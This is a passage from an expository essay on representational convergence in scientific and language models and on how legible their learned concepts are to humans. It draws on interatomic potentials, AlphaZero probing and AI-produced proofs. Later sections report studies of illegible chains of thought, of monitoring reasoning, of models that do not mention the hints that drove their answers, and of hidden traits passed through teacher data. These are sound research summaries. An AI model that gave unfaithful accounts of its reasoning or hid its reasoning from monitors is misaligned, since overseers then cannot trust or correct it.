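E = Σᵢ φ(atoms near atom i), with Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

where φ is the trained network, rᵢ is the position of atom i and Fᵢ is the force on it. Training adjusts φ until the energies and forces match those from DFT. According to Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, developers have typically trained each potential on data from a single DFT setup. This keeps the data consistent, but it also trains the potential to reproduce that setup's errors.

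### Fifty-nine models compared

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) compares the last-layer representations of 59 models. The 59 include a random baseline and three language models, each counted three times, once for each way of prompting it.

| Entries | What they learned from |
|---|---|
| 34 interatomic potentials | DFT energies and forces, listed under PBE for 30 of them |
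| 11 protein models | Natural protein sequences, structures from the Protein Data Bank (mostly measured in laboratories), or both |
| 9 language-model entries | Internet text |
| 4 molecule models | Molecular structures, mostly written as text strings, without DFT energies |
| 1 baseline | Nothing |

Edamadaka and colleagues took inputs from five datasets: two of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. They used four measures to study the models' representations. One compares nearest neighbours, and another compares all distances. A third estimates how many dimensions a representation effectively uses. The fourth, information imbalance, tests how well closeness in one model's representation predicts closeness in another's.

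On materials, the more accurately a potential predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate one, Meta's UMA Medium. How similar two potentials' representations were depended more on training data than on architecture. For example, an eSEN and an EquiformerV2 potential both trained on the OMat24 dataset were more alike than two eSEN potentials trained on different datasets.

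The pattern reversed on large molecules unlike anything in most of the potentials' training data. The models grouped by architecture, and nearly all of them produced similar representations that lacked information needed to describe the molecules. These representations matched less closely in nearest neighbours than they did on familiar materials, but more closely in overall distances. High similarity between models can therefore mean that their representations lack the same information.

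### Reality or PBE

Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models learn "a common underlying representation of physical reality". However, the researchers measured accuracy against DFT energies calculated with PBE, so a potential counted as more accurate if it reproduced PBE more closely. Nearly all the potentials in the materials comparison had also learned from PBE data. The same trend would appear if the potentials were converging on PBE, including its errors.

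MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. Its training data were also computed with a different kind of functional, which could explain the difference equally well.

Models that never saw DFT energies provide better evidence of convergence toward the world rather than the data generator. On small molecules, models trained on text strings resembled the potentials more than language models have been found to resemble vision models. Even general language models showed some resemblance to the potentials. But the researchers point out that because the small molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, a string listing a molecule's atoms and bonds contains most of the relevant information. The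 models may therefore represent the same molecules as similar without having learned the same physics.

Sequence-based and structure-based protein models were almost twice as similar to each other as the best-matching pairs of models for small molecules. No DFT simulator can explain that agreement, but some of the protein models take both kinds of input, which may raise the measured similarity.

The two hypotheses predict different results only where PBE is wrong. If potentials converge toward reality, those trained on r²SCAN should resemble those trained on PBE about as closely as the PBE-trained ones resemble each other. If they converge toward their simulator, potentials trained on the same functional should resemble each other more than those trained on different functionals.

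Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They tried to reconstruct each potential's representation from another's with a linear map, where an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means almost nothing carried over. Among four potentials with different designs and data, the average error was 0.66. It fell to 0.37 when they fitted a separate map for each small neighbourhood. These errors show much less agreement than the word "convergence" suggests. Chorna and colleagues explain that training constrains the representation only weakly, because a potential could store the energy in one number and use the rest of its representation for something unrelated.

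Chorna and colleagues also compared four versions of MACE and found an average error of 0.31. Two of these were trained on Kaplan and colleagues' dataset, one with labels from the PBE functional and the other with labels from r²SCAN. These two differed about as much as versions trained on different datasets, which Chorna and colleagues take as a sign that the functional changes the representation significantly. But two MACE models trained on the same OMat24 data with different procedures had an error of about 0.33, so changing the functional had no larger effect than an ordinary change in training.

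Other results suggest that much of what a potential learns from PBE is not specific to PBE. Huang and colleagues found that a potential first trained on PBE-type data needed less r²SCAN data afterwards. They first had to adjust the energy scale for each element, because raw energies from different functionals have different, physically meaningless zero points. This result gives limited support to the view that models converge toward the world rather than the data generator, because PBE and r²SCAN approximate the same physics and may share errors.

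### Checking potentials against measurements

A potential's error against experiment combines its departure from DFT with DFT's own error. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained potentials on five functionals and compared them with measurements on simple molecules and solids. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors:

| Calculation or model | Cohesive energy (eV per atom) | Lattice constant (Å) | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
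|---|---|---|---|
| PBE itself | 0.26 | 0.08 | 16.5 |
| Potential trained on PBE | 0.53 | 0.08 | 18.4 |
| Potential trained on r²SCAN | 0.53 | 0.03 | 11.5 |

The lattice constant is the spacing of the repeating unit in a crystal. The PBE-trained potential gets it wrong by as much as PBE does, while the r²SCAN-trained potential is much more accurate. For this property, the potentials seem to have learned to reproduce their simulator's results, and the choice of simulator determines how closely they match real crystals.

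The pattern is different for cohesive energy, the energy needed to pull a solid apart into single atoms. The potential's total error is 0.53 eV per atom, and PBE's is 0.26. If the potential's own errors are independent of PBE's, the squares add, so the potential contributes √(0.53² − 0.26²), or about 0.46 eV per atom, which is more than PBE's error. The training data consist mostly of slightly disturbed solids and contain little information about isolated atoms.

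Potentials also fall short of their simulator on minerals. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) tested potentials on about 1,500 measured mineral structures. Practical work needs densities within 2 to 3 percent, but the average error was 5.34 percent for UMA and 6.89 percent for a MACE model trained on OMat24. On ten minerals for which they also had DFT results, the potentials were off by 5.2 percent and DFT by 2.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the simulations with potentials included thermal motion, which standard DFT values leave out. Still, it suggests that a large part of the error comes from the potentials rather than from DFT.

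Mannan and colleagues also found that a potential's score on a standard DFT-based benchmark poorly predicted its accuracy on measured properties. They call the usual practice circular because developers train potentials on DFT results and then test them on more DFT results.

Comparing potentials trained on different functionals can reveal errors that potentials trained on one functional would share. Kellner and colleagues used measurements on molecules and solids to weight their five potentials, then simulated 21 liquids. The more the weighted combinations differed in their predicted density for a liquid, the larger the error against experiment tended to be. In liquid gallium, the simulations contained the same two kinds of local arrangement but in different proportions, and they matched the measured curve best where the proportions made no difference. However, three of the five functionals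 are versions of PBE and two are versions of r²SCAN, so they may still share errors that this method cannot detect.

A single network can also learn several functionals and keep them separate. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2025) trained a potential called SevenNet-Omni on 15 databases with 13 different computational setups. A label selects which setup the network imitates. Its relative error on measured thermal conductivity was 0.348 when it imitated PBE and 0.242 when it imitated r²SCAN, although r²SCAN data made up only about 0.5 percent of its training set. A MACE potential trained on nearly the same r²SCAN data, without the other data, had an error of 0.334. The paper attributes the improvement to knowledge transferred from the PBE data. If this is right, adding data from a less accurate simulator brought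 the network's predictions closer to measured values when labels distinguished the simulators.

Developers can also train models directly on measurements. In *Refining Machine Learning Potentials through Thermodynamic Theory of Phase Transitions*, Fuchs and Zavadlav (2025) adjust a potential until the simulated material melts or changes its crystal structure at the measured temperatures.

### An accidental planted error

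A flaw in several widely used databases resembles the planted errors of the small-world experiments. PBE describes some metal oxides badly, so the databases add a correction called Hubbard U that raises the energy of eight metals, including iron, nickel and chromium. They apply it only when the simulated cell contains oxygen or fluorine.

Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026) show the consequence in *Better without U*. In plain PBE, a slab of 72 chromium atoms has an energy of −673 eV, an oxygen molecule has −9.9 eV, and the two far apart in one cell have −683 eV, the expected sum. In the databases, the cell with both has a higher energy, because the distant oxygen triggers the correction for the chromium. A potential trained on such data learns that energy rises sharply when oxygen comes near these metals.

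A MACE model trained on OMat24 wrongly predicts that oxygen does not bind to any of the eight metals and is repelled from more than 4 Å away, although iron, for example, rusts. An eSEN potential, which has a different architecture, made a similar mistake with fluorine on iron. Interfaces between palladium or aluminium and their oxides, which receive no correction, were unaffected. Potentials trained on an older database had a milder form of the problem, even though OMat24 is over 60 times larger. Warford and colleagues link the severity to how many training examples contain corrected metals with only a little oxygen.

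Better labels helped. Potentials trained on data without the correction gave sensible results, even one initialized from the faulty OMat24 model. Shifting the corrected energies to match plain PBE also reduced the error.

This is good evidence that potentials with different architectures can converge on an error in their data, but not all of them do. Kim and colleagues found that UMA and another potential, DPA, handled oxygen on cobalt and nickel well despite having been trained on affected databases. Both were also trained on data without the correction, but the researchers do not know whether that or their design explains the result. SevenNet-Omni reproduced the error when imitating the affected databases and avoided it when imitating an unaffected one, much as a network trained on two versions of Othello can switch between rules.

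UMA's result also complicates the 59-model comparison. The other potentials come to resemble UMA Medium, yet many of them make a serious error about oxygen that UMA avoids. A similarity score averaged over thousands of structures can evidently miss such a disagreement.

### DFT and language models as teachers

Agreement between models trained on DFT data is better evidence about the world than agreement between models trained on a language model's text. DFT calculates energies from the equations of quantum mechanics, with an approximation in one term, instead of learning them from what people have written. It can therefore provide information about arrangements of atoms that nobody has measured or described, whereas a language model asked about an obscure bridge can draw only on its training text.

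DFT's errors also differ from a language model's. Given the same atoms and settings, DFT returns essentially the same energy each time, so the training data it produces contain no sampling noise or writing style. Many of its errors have known physical causes, so researchers can predict which materials they will affect. Researchers can also replace the functional and recalculate the same structures. They have no comparable list of a language model's factual errors and cannot correct them all by changing one term.

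The selective Hubbard correction is closer to a language model's habits because it follows a human convention about which calculations to correct. Potentials learned this convention as if it were physics, even though it can make the energy assigned to a metal atom depend on an oxygen molecule too far away to affect the atom.

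## What each kind of data predicts for human legibility

A model can gain a concept because training rewards it, or inherit the concept from its starting point. Training rewards a concept if having it helps the model predict the data better or pass more checks. An inherited concept stays as long as training gives no reason to change it, but it is less secure because the training signal does not restore it if it fades.

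When a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the total momentum is 6 kg m/s and the final speed is 2 m/s. A student trained on a teacher's physics lessons has to predict the sentence that gives the momentum, so training rewards some representation of momentum. A network that starts from random weights and is rewarded only for getting the final speed right may not need one. It could work with the speed of the carts' common centre of mass, which is also 2 m/s. Doubling both masses would distinguish the two quantities, because the momentum would rise to 12 kg m/s while the speed stayed the same. People understand both quantities, but a researcher who probed only for momentum might conclude that the network had no legible concept.

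If a model learns from human text before it is rewarded for correct final speeds, it probably already has the concept of momentum. The reward does not require the model to keep that concept, but it puts little pressure on the model to change a method that works.

### Four predictions

In the table, a "twin" is a model with the same design, size and accuracy that learned from human text.

| Training data | Concepts that training rewards | Concepts the model inherits | Prediction | What would count against it |
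|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text | Those that predict the teacher's text, including its errors and habits | None from random weights; the teacher's accidental directions if both share a base model | Mostly human concepts, mixed with some that belong to the teacher | Human concepts are much harder to find than in a twin |
| Textbook-style text | Those that the lessons name, define and use, along with the lesson templates | As for teacher-written text | Concepts on the topic list are easier to find than in a twin | Listed concepts are no easier to find than unlisted ones or those in a twin |
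| Verifier-checked data, after pretraining on human text | Whatever makes more answers pass | Nearly all of the base model's concepts | Legibility starts near the base model's and may decline as reward training continues | Most of the improvement soon depends on new features that nobody can interpret |
| Verifier-checked data, from random weights | Whatever makes more answers pass | No learned concepts, only the design, the rules and the input format | Human concepts appear where they help with the task, alongside unfamiliar ones | Human concepts cannot be decoded, or people cannot learn the unfamiliar ones |

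The evidence on teacher-written text is mixed. When Gupte and colleagues trained models on the models' own output, human concepts became harder to read from single features in Pythia, but the damage in Gemma was mostly repairable. The models had already been trained on human text, so the experiment does not show what a student would learn from a teacher alone.

The textbook prediction relies on the structure that people gave the lessons, such as definitions and ordered steps. Finke and colleagues could decode story labels from their students, but they had no twin for comparison. The prediction also applies only to the subjects listed in the syllabus. A student taught from a physics syllabus might have an easily readable concept of momentum but a confused concept of friendship, which the syllabus doesn't cover.

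Reward training on a pretrained model has mostly produced modest measured changes in features and attention heads, as predicted. But most of these measurements come from small models and short training runs, so they provide little evidence about how much a long run might change.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is the best-studied model that learned from a verifier without human examples. It started from random weights and learned chess from data it generated by playing itself. The rules of chess are the verifier, because they determine which moves are legal and who has won. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead, and training moves the network's outputs toward the search's choices and the actual results of the games.

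McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human chess concepts could be decoded from AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written functions to score features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player has both bishops. They took positions from 100,000 human games, and usually trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

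Each layer studied encodes a position in 16,384 numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 penalised the squares of the weights, but the probes on these layers penalised the absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Each probe therefore relies on a small part of the layer's activity and is less able to construct the concept itself.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. The network evidently calculates some consequences of possible moves before the search begins. Many concepts were easier to decode from the network's activity than from the raw board, and a second training run gave similar results.

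Some human concepts were missing or hard to find. Probes did poorly on several features of pawn structure, perhaps because these involve many squares and the penalty pushes probes to use fewer. Scores for threats and material balance peaked in early layers and then fell sharply, so a search of the last layer alone would have missed these concepts. The later layers may have discarded the information after using it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

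McGrath and colleagues also found that White could capture Black's queen in all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's decoded score was too favourable to White. Many of these positions occurred halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches more deeply during exchanges, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for an unfinished one, but AlphaZero's network does. Errors in decoding a human concept can therefore show how the model's own concept differs.

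These results are better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement between two student models with the same teacher. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it could not have copied its concepts from human players. More likely, people and AlphaZero found some of the same quantities useful because they were trying to win the same game.

But people chose the game and AlphaZero's input format. The network receives a separate grid for each kind of piece, along with channels for castling rights and repeated positions. It also sees the board from the side of the player about to move. AlphaZero therefore received the distinction between "mine" and "theirs" in its input, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn it from lists of moves. A network that learned chess from unlabelled photographs of boards would be a harder test.

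McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limits of probes apply here. Probes also find only the concepts researchers test for, so a long list of decoded human concepts does not show how much of the network's knowledge is missing from the list.

### New concepts for four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for that missing knowledge by starting from AlphaZero's activity rather than from a list of human concepts. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Playing these positions well probably required something the network had learned late in training. For each position, they looked for a sparse direction in the network's activity that separated AlphaZero's chosen continuation from several inferior ones at every move.

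Many of these directions might apply to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on example positions, then tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

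A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the nineteenth layer, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for human positions, although the boards were about equally varied. A concept passed if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

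Both filters affect what the result can show. The network that learned the concepts was an earlier version of its teacher, and a shared starting point makes transfer easier, as it does in subliminal learning. The novelty score compares AlphaZero's activity on two sets of games and does not measure what human players know, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could count as new.

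The final test was on people. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
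|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew the bishop. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but could explain the detour after seeing the continuation. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

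Another grandmaster did not seem to learn a concept about playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns. The player chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its choice in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize other principles, such as bringing the king to safety early. They also linked AlphaZero's concepts to familiar ones such as space and king safety, so much of the novelty may be in how AlphaZero combines and ranks known concepts.

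The study is too small to show how much people can learn from AlphaZero. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so the players may have picked up its general style rather than the selected concepts. In the test on networks, training on a concept's examples also improved play in random positions, though by less.

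Grandmasters are also unusually well prepared to learn from chess positions, and the filters had already removed most of the candidate concepts. The study therefore supports the prediction that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a model trained without human examples, but it does not show that they could learn most of them, or that chess beginners could learn any.

Learning a concept also does not reveal the whole algorithm, because a grandmaster who can apply the concept still does not know how AlphaZero detects it or weighs it against others. Schut and colleagues did find that strengthening the directions for known strategic themes could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on those themes, so the network probably uses those directions.

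### Readable reasoning under reward

When a language model reasons in writing, people can read its reasoning as well as study its internal activity, which gives them a separate way to test what reward training preserves. The model learns its vocabulary and grammar in pretraining, while training against an answer key rewards only the final answer. The reasoning should therefore stay readable only as long as readable writing helps the model reach the answer or training leaves the writing unchanged.

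*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, a pretrained model that DeepSeek trained further with rewards for correct answers, without first showing it worked solutions. R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek began with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

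Later measurements disagree about how general the problem is. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that many of the 14 reasoning models tested wrote partly unintelligible reasoning followed by clear answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning was less readable on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer from only the readable parts, accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggests that the unreadable parts contributed to correct answers. But among repeated attempts at the same question, those with less readable reasoning were not correct more often.

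OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) instead measured how well one model could detect properties of another model's behaviour from its reasoning, and the results were more reassuring. Longer reasoning was generally more informative, and reward training at the scale OpenAI tested did not substantially reduce the monitor's success. The two papers' results are compatible because a monitor can succeed even if many sentences are hard for people to follow.

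Formatting features grew stronger in Du and colleagues' experiment, which suggests one reason reward can preserve orderly text, at least at first. Reward reinforces some readable structure if a checker requires a particular layout or if separate steps help the model calculate. It doesn't similarly reinforce explanations that only a human reader needs.

Readable reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 percent on one benchmark and 20 percent on another.

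Written reasoning can still be useful, because a model that cannot solve a long problem in a single step has to use its text as working memory. Researchers can check whether a model does this by editing the text. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 by writing 340 and 68, and someone changes the 340 to 350 before the model continues. If it then answers 418, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, it may have already known the product or noticed the mistake.

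### Proofs that people came to understand

A model's finished proofs are further removed from its internals than its reasoning is. In October and November 2026, AI systems proved or refuted several famous conjectures, and Lean checked many of the results. People understood some of the results more quickly than others.

Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October. At the time, people understood almost none of the proofs. One result was the Unique Games Conjecture, the claim that it is hard to find even a poor solution to certain systems of equations that have a nearly perfect one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper unreadable without AI help. Its claims were scattered, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

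By the end of the month, after studying the proof with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz was offering other specialists a "mental map" of it. The map describes the main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". Hadamard codes are a standard tool in the field, so although the construction had first seemed alien, experts could relate at least part of it to something they already knew.

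The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, became easier to follow even sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs in both ordinary language and Lean, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version established a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

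In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on random inputs. Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had worked through the proof and understood it. He accepted the proof as correct without fully understanding it himself, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

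Lean can show that a proof is correct without anyone understanding why, but people still have to read the statement it checked. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems. A human reader had to confirm that the formal statement matched the published conjecture, and Lean did not check the accompanying article.

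People can come to understand why a theorem is true without understanding a model's proof of it. *Even more on AI and math* describes a proof of more than seven pages that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced for one of the author's own open problems. The author, a specialist, could not grasp the intuition behind it, so they wrote a new proof of about two pages, which established a slightly stronger result. Knowing the answer in advance helped, but the author is unsure whether reading the AI's proof gave them any further intuition.

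In other cases, experts do identify the model's own idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone* reports the mathematician Will Sawin's explanation of an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The key idea was to keep a scale fixed within each number system while moving to richer and richer systems. Sawin wrote that no human had found it obvious why this would work.

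A reader can understand a proof completely and still learn little about the model that found it. Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but the equation does not show how someone found the factors. One person might have tried every prime up to 83, while another noticed that 8,051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A proof likewise omits the failed attempts and whatever led the model to try the approach that worked. People may also have rewritten the proof, so its clarity may come from them rather than from the model.

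Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that a human solver shares the thinking behind a solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. He considers access to the AI model the closest substitute. With access, mathematicians can ask the model for explanations, but these are also model outputs and can omit the real basis for an answer, as the reasoning in Anthropic's experiments did.

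These proofs are therefore weak evidence for the prediction about pretrained models. Models that learned from human mathematics produced arguments that experts could often connect to human concepts. But experts have studied the best-known proofs the most, and hundreds of less famous ones may be harder to understand.

### Hidden structure in a teacher's text

Training on teacher-written text may make a student model seem easier to understand than it is. The student can acquire structure specific to its teacher even when every sentence in the corpus is clear and probes find the expected human concepts. In subliminal learning, a student picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers that looked meaningless to people. A probe for momentum or latitude would not reveal such a preference. People might trust their account of a teacher-trained student more than they should, whereas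 the unfamiliar concepts of a model like AlphaZero at least give them a reason to investigate.

The objection is right that people cannot see this structure in the text, but it may still be legible inside the model. Blank and colleagues traced the owl preference to a direction in the model's activity that they could measure, add and remove. Once researchers know what such a direction does, they can describe it in ordinary terms. Developers can also reduce this kind of transfer by using different base models for the student and teacher.

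Where hidden structure remains, comparing students of different teachers could help locate it. But Blank and colleagues' students learned random directions as well as recognisable traits, so some of the features found this way might not match any human concept, even if researchers could measure their effect on the output.
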